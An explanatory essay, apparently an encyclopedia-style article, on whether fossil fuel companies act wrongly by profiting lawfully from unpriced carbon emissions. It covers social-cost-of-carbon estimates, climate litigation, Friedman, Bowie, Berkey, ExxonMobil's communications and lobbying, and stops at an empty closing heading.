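# Fossil fuel companies, unpriced carbon and the market failures approach to business ethics

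## Carbon emissions as an unpriced cost

Burning oil, gas and coal releases carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the atmosphere for centuries and warms the planet. The warming damages crops, health and property, and in most of the world neither the company that sells the fuel nor the customer who burns it pays for that damage. Selling the fuel is legal almost everywhere, so business ethicists ask whether a firm does wrong when it lawfully earns money from a product whose price leaves out much of its cost. Oil is a particularly awkward case for the market failures approach, the philosopher Joseph Heath's view that firms may seek profit only in ways that do not create or exploit market failures. A similar question applies to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, if their work exposes the public to a risk of catastrophe that no price reflects.

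A negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction and that the price does not include. Suppose a paper mill on a river sells paper at $100 a tonne. The first tonne each day costs the mill $21 to make, and each further tonne costs a dollar more than the last because the mill has to run older machines and pay overtime. The eightieth tonne costs $100, so a mill that considers only its profit makes 80 tonnes. But each tonne also puts waste into the river, which costs a fishery downstream $30 in lost catch. The fiftieth tonne costs the mill $70 and the fishery $30, which adds up to the $100 a buyer will pay, so every tonne after that costs more in total than it is worth.

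Economists state the general rule in terms of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Output is efficient where

price = private marginal cost + marginal external cost.

The mill considers only its private marginal cost, so it produces until that cost equals the price and makes 30 tonnes too many. On those 30 tonnes it earns $435 and the fishery loses $900. If the fishery paid the mill $600 a day to stop at 50 tonnes, both would be better off. The original outcome therefore falls short of Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. An externality is one kind of market failure, a breakdown of one of the conditions under which competitive markets produce an efficient outcome.

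### Taxes and bargains

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), a tax equal to the damage the activity causes. A tax of $30 a tonne adds the damage to the mill's own costs, so the mill cuts back to 50 tonnes without anyone ordering it to. The government has to know the size of the damage, but it needs to know nothing about the mill's machines. The tax does not compensate anybody. The fishery still loses $1,500 a day on the remaining 50 tonnes, while the mill's $1,500 goes to the treasury. The efficiency rule does not settle whether anyone owes the fishery that money.

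Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the tax might be unnecessary. If the law makes clear who holds the right to the river, and if bargaining costs nothing, the two firms will arrive at 50 tonnes by themselves, whoever holds the right. If the mill has the right to pollute, the fishery will pay it to cut back, as in the $600 deal. If the fishery has the right to clean water, the mill will buy permission for only 50 tonnes, since beyond that its profit on a tonne is less than the $30 it would have to pay. Coase also insisted that the harm is reciprocal, in that there would be no damage if nobody fished there, and moving the fishery may be the cheapest cure. He did not think that bargaining is usually free, and much of his article is about what to do when it is expensive. In those cases he advised comparing a tax with the other available arrangements, including leaving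 things as they are.

Bargaining between emitters and the people they harm is hopeless for carbon dioxide. Every emitter affects everyone alive, so the parties number in the billions. Anyone who paid an oil company to leave a barrel in the ground would bear the whole expense but share the benefit with the rest of the world, which gives each person a reason to wait for others to pay. Many of the people who will suffer most of the damage are not yet born and cannot bargain. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Sukhoi, 2026) describes a Stanford study according to which a tonne emitted in 1990 does about ten times as much damage by 2100 as it had done by 2020. No legal system has given people a right to a stable climate that they could sell, or enforce against every emitter on Earth.

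Governments can bargain on behalf of their citizens, but they face a similar difficulty. Most of the damage from any one country's emissions falls abroad, so countries do not act quickly. Brookings' *The danger of dismissing market failures* points out that they would if each suffered damage in proportion to its own emissions. That leaves something like Pigou's remedy, a carbon price, which is a tax or tradable permit that makes emitters pay for each tonne they emit.

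### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

To set such a price at the efficient level, a government needs to know the social cost of carbon, the estimated money value of all the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method in four steps. Modellers first project population and economic output, and use these to project emissions. They then use a climate model to estimate the resulting temperatures and sea levels, and damage functions to convert those into money losses. Finally, they discount each year's losses and add them up to get a single present value. The social cost is the increase in this value, per tonne, when they add a small pulse of carbon dioxide to the projected emissions.

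Estimates of the social cost of carbon depend heavily on the discount rate. At 3 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today, and at 2 percent as about $14. Part of the case for discounting is that future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Another part, pure time preference, counts a loss for less simply because it comes later. Whether that is defensible when the loss falls on somebody else is an ethical dispute that climate modelling can't settle. Rennert and colleagues' preferred estimate is $185, compared with $44 from an older version of DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model. They attribute $105 of the $141 difference to their lower discount rate. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* also finds, in a regression across published estimates, that one more percentage point of pure time preference lowers the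 estimate by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

The damage functions matter too, and they are where the recent literature has changed most. In the $185 estimate, deaths from heat and cold account for $90, agriculture for $84 and sea-level rise for only $2. The model covers just four kinds of damage. Van Deelen (2026) reports on a study in which including harm to the oceans doubled the social cost of carbon. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024) surveyed experts, who thought that the literature left out damages and discounted too heavily, and then reweighted published estimates to match their views.

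*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) gives by far the highest of the prominent estimates. Earlier work compared countries in their unusually hot and cool years and found that a permanent degree of warming reduces output by 1 to 3 percent. Bilal and Känzig instead used fluctuations in global temperature, which predict droughts, storms and extreme rain much better than one country's temperature does, and found a reduction of over 20 percent.

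| Source | Discounting | Dollars per tonne of CO2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (2023 version of DICE) | Set within the model | 66 | |
| Rennert and colleagues | 3% | 80 | 12 to 197 |
| Rennert and colleagues | 2.5% | 118 | 23 to 280 |
| Rennert and colleagues, preferred | 2% | 185 | 44 to 413 |
| Rennert and colleagues | 1.5% | 308 | 94 to 626 |
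| *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* | Matched to expert opinion | 283 | 32 to 874 |
| Bilal and Känzig | 2% time preference | Over 1,200 | 399 to 2,015 |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, except in the last row, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval. The 2 percent in that row is a rate of pure time preference, which is not quite the same quantity as the 2 percent in the row for Rennert and colleagues.

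Bilal and Känzig get the $1,200 figure by extrapolating from temperature shocks that fade over several years to permanent warming, and they concede that their method captures adaptation only imperfectly. When they used country-level temperatures in the same model, they got $149. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which temperature record best shows the damage. One new method with so wide an interval does not settle that, but it gives some reason to suspect that the older figures are too low. Even the older figures are large relative to the price of fuel. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the unpriced damage is about $28 a barrel using the DICE figure and $80 using the preferred figure of Rennert and colleagues.

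The US government no longer keeps an official estimate of the social cost of carbon. Federal agencies had used one since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The last, from the Biden administration, was $190 a ton (Chemnick, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, 2025). A White House memorandum of 5 May 2025, Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies they would have "few to none" occasions to put a money value on emissions. When a statute requires one, they must follow a 2003 circular that counts only domestic effects and uses discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*. At the 7 percent rate, $100 of damage a century from now is valued at about 12 cents today.

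Clark's stated reason is that the estimates are too uncertain and would mislead the public. The estimates are uncertain, but a regulator who leaves the damage out of a cost-benefit calculation in effect counts it as zero, which is below the low end of every range in the table.

### What emitters pay

Actual carbon prices are far below most of these estimates. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 pricing policies, covering just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average of nearly $21 a tonne. Counting the remaining 71 percent at zero lowers the average to about $6. Coverage has grown since 2010, when it was 7 percent of carbon dioxide emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. These figures leave out ordinary fuel taxes, which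 also charge drivers for burning petrol, and fuel subsidies, which have the opposite effect. The $6 average is therefore a rough guide to how much of the damage emitters pay for, but only very large corrections would bring it near $185.

Accountants sort an oil company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct releases from its own operations, such as flaring gas at a well. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, such as electricity for a refinery. Scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain, including product emissions, which are released when customers burn the fuel and make up the large majority of the total. A company can therefore run its rigs on wind power and report falling emissions from its operations while selling as much oil as before. Most of the litigation depends on whether the company is legally responsible for product emissions.

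### What the law requires in late 2026

Calling an oil company's business lawful means that the company holds its licences, obeys the pollution rules and pays any carbon price that applies, not that courts have examined the climate damage and approved it. Several courts are examining it now, but in the leading cases no final judgment yet requires an oil company to cut the emissions from its products or pay for the harm they cause.

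The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025. It found that states have a duty under international law to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies, and that a state may commit a wrongful act by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. The opinion is not binding and concerns the conduct of states, so it affects companies only through the actions of governments and national courts. Governments are still working out how to respond. The Dutch government's *Reactie van het kabinet op het advies van het IGH inzake klimaatverandering* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 16 November 2026, discusses what the opinion means for the Netherlands. Three days earlier, the Norwegian Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields in a judgment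 on how governments must assess the environmental impact of such projects. A project may therefore turn out to be unlawful even if the government has approved it. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, finds both advances and setbacks in the judgment.

The Dutch case against Shell is the closest thing to a direct limit on a company. In 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030, a ruling that AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) describes as historic at the time. The claim covers scopes 1, 2 and 3. In November 2024 an appeal court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on a percentage for an individual company. Milieudefensie (2026), the environmental group that brought the case, objects that a duty without a number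 is too open-ended. Shell argues that lawmakers, not courts, should set such limits, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). The Dutch Supreme Court heard both sides on 22 May 2026, and its judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that the French oil company TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, as Sarliève (2026) reports in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*. However, the court did not make the company directly liable for what those customers do, according to Euronews' *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions* (2026).

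In Germany, the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the power company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake that warming had swollen. He asked for under half a percent, matching RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his claim in a final judgment because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1 percent. But it also held that German property law can in principle make a large emitter liable for climate damage on another continent. RWE burned the coal itself, so the ruling does not settle how a German court would treat a company that only sells the fuel.

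State and local governments in the United States have been suing oil companies for nine years, but no case has reached trial (Climate Solutions News, *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case*, 2026). The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, and the US Supreme Court heard argument in the case on 5 October 2026. The justices must decide whether federal law rules out state-law claims over the effects of global emissions, and whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case so early. The companies argue that the Constitution and the federal Clean Air Act both bar the suit. Boulder's lawyer answered that the case is about deception, not emissions, but Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, found that the justices treated it as a dispute over pollution between states in much of their questioning. Justice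 Samuel Alito has recused himself, so the court could split 4-4, which would leave in place the Colorado ruling that let the suit go ahead. Beveridge & Diamond, in *Climate Change and State Authority*, expects a decision before July 2027. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, counts more than two dozen similar suits that may depend on the outcome.

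In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency rescinded its endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, along with the vehicle emission standards that rested on it. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* cites the rule. The rescission complicates the oil companies' argument that the Clean Air Act leaves no room for state suits over greenhouse gases, because the agency that administers the Act now says it lacks authority to regulate those gases under it. The justices spent little time on the point in October.

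## Whether obeying the law is enough

Suppose an oil company obeys the law, pays a carbon price wherever a government charges one, and otherwise sells as much oil as it profitably can. Its managers could defend this with three claims. The first is that they owe it to shareholders or to society to earn the largest profit the law allows. The second is that lawmakers, not companies, should decide what a company pays for the harm it causes. The third is that companies leave lawmakers free to decide this, and neither mislead the public nor buy the result. If all three claims hold, a carbon price of zero is a public decision, and a company that acts on it does nothing wrong.

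These claims are in tension. Lobbying is legal and can be very profitable for an oil company, so a manager with a duty to make the owners as much money as the law allows also seems to have a duty to campaign against carbon taxes. But the more companies campaign, the harder it is to believe that society, rather than the companies, chose the price of carbon. Anyone who wants to keep the whole defence needs a reason why the duty to make money doesn't extend to politics.

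### Friedman on pollution

The economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the best-known argument for profit within the law in *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for the New York Times. He argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders and should run the business as they wish. He wrote that they usually want to make as much money as possible while following the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom".

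Pollution is one of Friedman's examples. He argued that an executive who spends more on reducing it than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. The money comes from shareholders if returns fall, from customers if prices rise, and from employees if wages fall. In effect, the executive levies a tax and decides how to spend it. Friedman thought this was a job for elected governments, which work under checks that no company has. He also doubted that executives would do it well, because they are experts in running their own business and have no way of knowing how large a share of a social problem is theirs to fix. If they try anyway, the shareholders may dismiss them, and customers may go to less scrupulous competitors.

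Friedman argued that people who say some problems are too urgent to wait for politics have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way undemocratically. He did not object to a sole proprietor giving up profit for a good cause, because that money is the proprietor's own.

When the paper mill on the river cuts its output from 80 tonnes to 50, it loses $435 a day and the fishery saves $900. Friedman would say that a manager who does this voluntarily is taxing the shareholders $435. One could equally say that the manager has stopped destroying $900 worth of other people's fish. Calling the loss a tax is right only if the shareholders were entitled to discharge waste into the river, and Friedman gives no argument that they were. His account of markets suggests they were not. He wrote that in an ideal free market all cooperation is voluntary and everyone who takes part benefits, but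 the fishery never agreed to the waste and gains nothing from it.

Friedman knew this, and in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) he used the pollution of a stream as a standard example of a problem that may justify government action. His solution to the mill's pollution is therefore a law. Until that law exists, his defence of the mill's profit depends on the public having had a fair chance to pass it, but he does not discuss lobbying in the essay.

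Friedman's rule also requires companies to follow "ethical custom," a phrase he never explains. If custom forbids knowingly harming strangers, the rule forbids a good deal that the law permits. But Friedman treats pollution control beyond legal requirements as a misuse of shareholders' money, so he can't have thought that the custom of 1970 demanded much of it. A reader who thinks custom has changed since then could accept his rule and still conclude that oil companies must do more than the law requires.

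### Two arguments for maximising profit

In *But What if Maximizing Profits Destroys the Planet?* (2025), the philosopher Brian Berkey distinguishes two arguments that defenders of profit-seeking often use together. What he calls the Property Rights Argument is that shareholders own the company, so managers have a fiduciary duty to act in their interest, which means earning them the highest returns. The Social Welfare Argument starts from the economic model of perfect competition, in which general profit-seeking satisfies people's preferences as fully as possible. Its defenders hold that real markets are close enough to the model for profit-seeking to work best in practice too.

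The model assumes, among other things, that there are no negative externalities. Burning a barrel of oil does about $80 of damage, on Rennert and colleagues' preferred estimate, and hardly anybody pays for it. It is difficult to say that a market with that much unpriced damage is close enough to the model.

Berkey himself says that the two arguments support incompatible rules. If owners have a right to the highest return, managers must respect it even when doing so makes society worse off, whereas if the aim is social welfare, owners have no right that overrides it. A defender could try to reconcile the two by saying that strong property rights are among the rules that make society best off. Berkey replies that the arguments would still imply different time horizons. Social welfare includes the welfare of future people, so the welfare argument implies that managers should maximise the company's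 profits over the indefinite long run. The property rights belong to current shareholders, so they give managers no reason to look after whoever buys the shares later.

He illustrates this with a house. An owner who plans to sell in about ten years hires a manager and asks for the highest possible return. In the last year, the plumbing and insulation need replacing. The manager can choose between good pipes and cheaper ones that will soon need expensive repairs, and between safe insulation and a cheaper, legal kind that many experts believe causes cancer. Neither the buyers nor most inspectors will notice the difference. The cheap versions are the right choice if the manager's job is to respect the owner's property rights, but if it is to maximise the long-run value of the house, the manager should buy the good ones at the owner's expense.

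The example depends on buyers not knowing about the pipes. If they knew, they would offer less, and the owner would have a reason to install good ones. Share prices similarly reflect what investors expect a company to earn long after today's shareholders have sold, so the two rules should agree more often than Berkey allows when he calls any overlap coincidental. But the insulation is a problem for anyone who thinks that lawful profit needs no further defence, because most people would think it wrong to install it even though it is legal and the owner wants it. Berkey notes that anyone who agrees has accepted that property rights can give way when other people face a deadly risk, and that this applies to shareholders' rights too.

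Oil company managers would act in much the same way under either rule. A manager who serves today's shareholders has little reason to leave the oil business, because the company has decades of expertise, equipment and political connections there and few of those advantages in clean energy. Fossil fuel companies provided only 1 percent of the world's investment in clean energy in 2023, according to International Energy Agency figures that Berkey cites.

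The long-run rule gives a company little reason to cut its emissions, even though warming will make companies in general poorer. Berkey cites a study estimating that holding warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C would save 3.5 percent of gross world product by 2100. But the rule requires each manager to maximise the profits of one company, and no company's emissions noticeably reduce its own profits. Cutting them costs the company money, and nearly all of the benefit goes to others. Some oil companies may also have no realistic prospect of surviving in a world that runs on clean energy. Their most profitable plan, even over the long run, is to extract as much as they can for a few decades and then close.

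A carbon tax would change every company's incentives at once. But a company that cannot survive the transition would lose from the tax, so either rule gives its managers a reason to fight it. Large oil companies have enough money and influence that they might win. Berkey concludes that severe climate change could follow even if every manager did what the profit rule requires. He does not claim that the established alternatives in business ethics would do better.

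This depends partly on how hard it is for the companies to leave the fossil fuel business. The Danish company Ørsted sold its oil and gas fields and became one of the world's largest builders of offshore wind farms, but it already had a large electricity business and was majority-owned by the Danish state. Berkey needs to assume only that some companies could not do the same, which seems safe.

None of this will trouble someone who thinks that owners have a right to their profits whatever the consequences. The more important objection for them is that people cannot authorise an agent to do what it would be wrong for them to do themselves, as *An Absurd Tax on our Fellow Citizens* (Jaworski 2013) argues about agents generally. If it is wrong to profit from damage that strangers bear, shareholders do not make it right by hiring a manager. Managers may well owe their shareholders the largest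 profit that it is permissible to earn, but ownership does not show that every lawful profit is permissible. The defence therefore has to rely on the law's authority to decide what companies pay for.

### Leaving the price to lawmakers

There is a good case for letting governments set the price of carbon. A manager who picked a published estimate of the damage from emissions would be deciding, without a mandate, how much the interests of future people count. A company that charged itself $185 a tonne while its competitors paid nothing would also lose business to them.

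The philosopher Norman Bowie, in *Morality, Money, and Motor Cars* (1990), argued on similar grounds that companies owe the environment no more than the law requires. He drew an analogy with the car industry. Safer, more expensive cars would save lives, but few people think a carmaker has to build the safest car it can. The public has accepted a compromise between safety and price, partly through what it buys and partly through the laws it supports. Bowie thought the public had accepted legal pollution in the same way.

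Purchases are poor evidence of this. Each driver can wait for others to pay extra for cleaner fuel, so drivers may go on buying petrol even if they would all vote for a tax that made everyone use less. People may also want things as citizens that they do not choose as shoppers. The second half of Bowie's position partly answers this objection. He holds that companies may lobby on most subjects but must not try to defeat or weaken environmental laws. Companies say they leave the trade-off to consumers and governments, so they contradict themselves if they then interfere with the government's decision.

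Bowie added that environmental laws are already at a disadvantage in politics, because their costs are immediate and fall on a few people, while their benefits come later and are spread across many. In the mill example, a tax of $30 a tonne would cost the mill $1,935 a day ($1,500 in tax and $435 in lost profit), while the fishery would gain only $900. The mill could therefore afford to spend more than twice as much to defeat the tax as the fishery could to win it, even though the tax would leave the mill, the fishery and the treasury $465 a day better off in total. The people who would gain from a carbon tax are much less able to lobby than the fishery, for the same reasons that they cannot bargain with emitters.

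In a 2013 revision, Bowie limited the ban to lobbying that protects an unfair advantage. A company has such an advantage if it harms the environment and the market has no way of making it pay for the harm. *Can Corporations Have (Moral) Responsibility Regarding Climate Change Mitigation?* (Säde Hormio, 2017) applies this to the fossil fuel industry, which arguably has such an advantage. The narrower ban therefore still covers an oil company's campaign against a carbon tax.

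In *Business, Ethics, and Global Climate Change* (2005), Denis Arnold and Keith Bustos rejected the other half of Bowie's position, that consumer demand and regulation together settle what companies owe. They argued that businesses in electricity generation and transport have climate duties of their own. W. Michael Hoffman had already argued in *Business and Environmental Ethics* (1991) that business should go beyond the law and also help governments to write it. Bowie had reason to be wary of companies helping to write the law, since they tend to use that role to serve their own interests.

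The objection from climate change is stronger than the car and mill examples suggest. Most people at risk of dying in car accidents live in the country that sets the safety standards, and most of them use cars. But most of the people American emissions harm live abroad or in the future. They did not buy the petrol and cannot vote in American elections. Congress may be accepting a risk on behalf of Americans when it leaves carbon unpriced, but it has no authority to accept one on behalf of farmers in Bangladesh.

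A defender of Bowie could answer that oil executives do not represent Bangladeshi farmers either. That is a good reason not to let executives set a price that binds everyone else, but nobody needs a mandate to stop doing harm. A manager who declines to install the carcinogenic insulation is not taking over parliament's authority. Even if lawmakers are the right people to set a general price for carbon, it does not follow that a company may treat the damage as free wherever they have not set one.

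### What Exxon knew and what it told the public

Even the claim that lawmakers should set the carbon price assumes that they and their voters can find out what the damage is. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, is the most thoroughly studied company in this respect.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared temperature projections reported by ExxonMobil's scientists with the warming that followed. They collected the projections from internal documents and journal articles that the scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003. Many came from the scientists' own models, and others from outside research.

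Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on whether the test allows for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists assumed and the actual levels. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C a decade, about what academic and government scientists predicted at the time. Supran and his colleagues also scored each projection on a scale where 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no change. The company's projections averaged 72 percent, while those the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

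These figures make it very hard to argue that Exxon had no good grounds to expect warming. Its management also received a briefing on the greenhouse effect in 1982. But the figures do not show that Exxon was hiding a discovery, because much of the research appeared in journals that anybody could read and outside scientists had reached the same results.

The more damaging evidence is that ExxonMobil told different audiences different things. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), Supran and Oreskes read 187 documents and recorded whether each one acknowledged or doubted that humans are warming the planet. Eighty-three percent of the journal articles and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged it. The company also ran advertorials, paid articles in the New York Times that resembled opinion pieces. Only 12 percent of these acknowledged it, while 81 percent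 expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil accused Supran and Oreskes of selecting documents to fit their conclusion. A more specific criticism was that Mobil had paid for most of the advertorials while Exxon had done most of the science, so the contrast between the advertorials and the science was partly a contrast between two companies. In 2020 Supran and Oreskes published an analysis with more documents and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. The criticism is a reason for caution about the exact percentages, but it does not explain why ExxonMobil kept publishing doubts after the merger, when it employed the scientists who knew better.

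The advertorials were part of a larger campaign. ExxonMobil belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. Drawing on work by Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway, Hormio describes how the industry copied the tobacco companies by paying sceptical scientists, organising media campaigns and attacking individual climate researchers. Journalists began to report a debate between two sides, although one side consisted of a handful of scientists, many of them funded by the industry. She cites a survey in which only 42 percent of Americans thought most scientists believed global warming was happening. In fact, at least 97 percent of publishing climate scientists agreed that humans were causing it.

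Hormio does not think that oil companies bear most of the blame for past emissions, because whole societies depended on fossil fuels and governments failed to act. But she thinks companies that spread misinformation took on an additional responsibility, because they went beyond selling fuel and used their power to shape public policy. In her view, it would be fair to make them pay compensation.

The campaign's effect is less certain. Hormio relies on the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, for the claim that the campaign set the treaty back by at least ten years. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that imposed no limits on developing countries or that would seriously harm the American economy. Industry lobbying probably influenced that vote, but senators would have worried about jobs and Chinese competition even without it. A company is to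 blame for deceiving voters even if the deception changed nothing. But showing that the deception is why carbon has no price would require evidence of what voters would otherwise have chosen.

Friedman's rule might be enough to condemn the campaign, since he allowed companies to compete only "without deception or fraud". Hormio is not sure that it is. The company deceived voters, not its shareholders, who profited, and the delay also helped its competitors, so it is unclear what the deception had to do with competition. Yet Friedman complained that socially responsible executives try to get by undemocratic means what they could not get by persuading a majority. Executives who mislead voters to prevent a tax are open to the same complaint and have less excuse.

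### Lobbying and carbon taxes

Much lobbying involves no deception. In *The climate lobby* (2018), Robert Brulle calculated from disclosure reports that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the US Congress on climate between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel companies spent about $370 million of this and electric utilities about $550 million. Industries that sell or burn large amounts of fossil fuel outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by roughly ten to one. The reports do not show which side a company was on, and some of the money went on lobbying for climate laws.

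Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to get round that problem in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019). They studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have made American emitters buy and trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. Meng and Rode used share price movements to estimate how much each listed company stood to gain or lose from the bill, and compared this with the company's spending on lobbying. The companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Overall, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 percent to 42 percent. They valued the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion.

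The calculation depends on a model of how money affects votes, and oil companies were only some of those that stood to lose from the bill. Still, it is the right kind of evidence for this question. It suggests that lobbying did real harm, but also that the bill could easily have failed without it. American voters and politicians had their own reasons for leaving carbon unpriced.

Many oil companies now say they support a carbon tax. In *The Impossible Love of Fossil Fuel Companies for Carbon Taxes*, Naef (2023) compares this to bakers lobbying for a tax on wheat. He looked for the views of the 100 largest oil and gas companies in their websites, reports and press coverage. Among the 50 largest, 78 percent of those with a position supported a carbon tax, compared with 29 percent among the other 50.

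The 78 percent is based on only a few companies. Naef found no position for three-fifths of the larger companies and left out companies that had merged or closed, so his percentages work out at about 14 supporters and 4 opponents. Few of the supporters named a price. TotalEnergies used $30 to $40 a tonne in its own planning, and an American lobby group backed by several large oil companies suggested a tax starting at $40. That comes to about $17 a barrel, roughly a fifth of the damage per barrel on the estimate that Rennert and colleagues prefer.

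Naef offers six explanations, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that a carbon tax hurts coal more than it hurts oil and gas. At $250 a tonne, the top of Chevron's expected range, the tax would add about $86 to a megawatt-hour of energy from coal and $50 to one from gas. Of the 50 largest coal companies, 12 percent supported a tax and 32 percent opposed one. Oil companies may also believe that people will go on driving and heating their homes whatever it costs, in which case customers would pay most of the tax. A single worldwide price would spare companies in countries that already have a carbon tax, such as Norway, from competing with foreign companies that pay nothing. And managers can plan investments more easily if they know what the tax will be.

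Naef's other two explanations are less flattering. Companies may expect governments never to agree on a serious tax, so they can support one without expecting to pay it. Or they may want to shift responsibility for climate change to politicians and voters. He compares this to BP's 2005 advertising campaign, which invited people to think about their own carbon footprint.

A gas producer that supports a carbon tax to ruin the coal industry acts selfishly but still helps lawmakers to price carbon, whereas a company that supports a tax because it expects never to pay it doesn't help them. The best way to tell these companies apart is to see what they do when somebody proposes an actual tax. In 2018, voters in Washington state considered a carbon fee that would have started at $15 a tonne. BP, which said it favoured carbon pricing, gave about $13 million to the campaign against the fee, and voters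 rejected it. BP said it opposed the measure because it exempted several large emitters. That may have been sincere, because BP later supported the emissions trading law that the state passed in 2021.

The evidence about ExxonMobil is worse. In 2021 one of its lobbyists, Keith McCoy, told undercover reporters from Greenpeace that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. The chief executive apologised and said that the remarks did not represent ExxonMobil's position. ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Total were also founding members of the Climate Leadership Council, which proposed an American carbon tax in 2017. In exchange for the tax, its original plan would have repealed much of the federal regulation of carbon dioxide and ended lawsuits against emitters over their emissions. The exchange could be good for the climate if the tax rate were high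 enough, but otherwise it would mainly benefit the companies.

### Whose failure lobbying is

A manager could accept all this and still blame politicians, arguing that companies ask for what they want and it is up to lawmakers to refuse. Jaworski, who writes about rent-seeking, takes this reply seriously because he thinks Heath's market failures approach leaves room for it. Rent-seeking usually means making money by getting favours from government instead of by serving customers better.

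Heath tells managers not to seek tariffs, form cartels or exploit customers' ignorance, because all of these make markets less efficient. Jaworski agrees that managers should not seek tariffs but objects to calling the resulting inefficiency a market failure. Economists normally use the term to identify who caused the inefficiency, and governments impose tariffs. He first made the point in *Moving Beyond Market Failure*, also from 2013. He argues that the label matters because it indicates who has to behave differently. If tariffs are a failure of government, a theory that forbids managers only to cause market failures seems to permit lobbying for tariffs.

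Jaworski's solution is to forbid managers to contribute to failures of either kind. He considers how Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, might have defended lobbying for a wasteful bailout by saying that the government was responsible for public money. Jaworski accepts that the officials who hand out the money commit the greater wrong. But the lobbyist also does wrong, just as a patient does wrong by pressing a doctor to prescribe painkillers improperly, even though it is the doctor who has the professional duty.

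Jaworski does not think all lobbying is wrong. He defines rent-seeking neutrally, as profit-seeking where politicians or officials decide who gets the gains, so whether it does harm has to be determined case by case. A gas company that lobbied for an adequate carbon tax would be seeking rents in this sense while also serving the public. He still recommends a general rule against rent-seeking, with exceptions, because managers are biased judges of whether their own requests benefit society and because the money would usually do more good spent on better products.

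His objection has less force against oil companies that lobby to stop a carbon tax than against companies that lobby for a tariff. A tariff creates a new inefficiency, while blocking a carbon tax preserves one that began in the market and that the government has left uncorrected. Heath seems to have seen this difference. His list of rules, as reported in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, forbids opposing regulation that corrects market imperfections and, separately, forbids seeking protection from competition. In a reply that Jaworski quotes, Heath adds that companies should respect the spirit of the explicit rules when the rules themselves fall short. On either view, a company that fights a carbon tax cannot excuse itself by blaming the lawmakers who gave in.

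The claim that companies leave lawmakers free to set the price is therefore false for ExxonMobil and others that took part in the campaigns of the 1990s. It is doubtful for companies that praise carbon taxes in general but fight specific proposals. It hardly makes sense for a state-owned producer such as Saudi Aramco, because the government that would have to tax the oil also owns most of the company. A small producer that has never lobbied or misled anyone can truthfully say that it had no part in keeping the price at zero, and Bowie would ask nothing more of it. Even so, the people abroad and in the future who bear most of the damage never accepted that price. Whether the producer may keep the profit depends on which profits are permissible, and the law does not settle that.

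## What the market failures approach asks of an oil company

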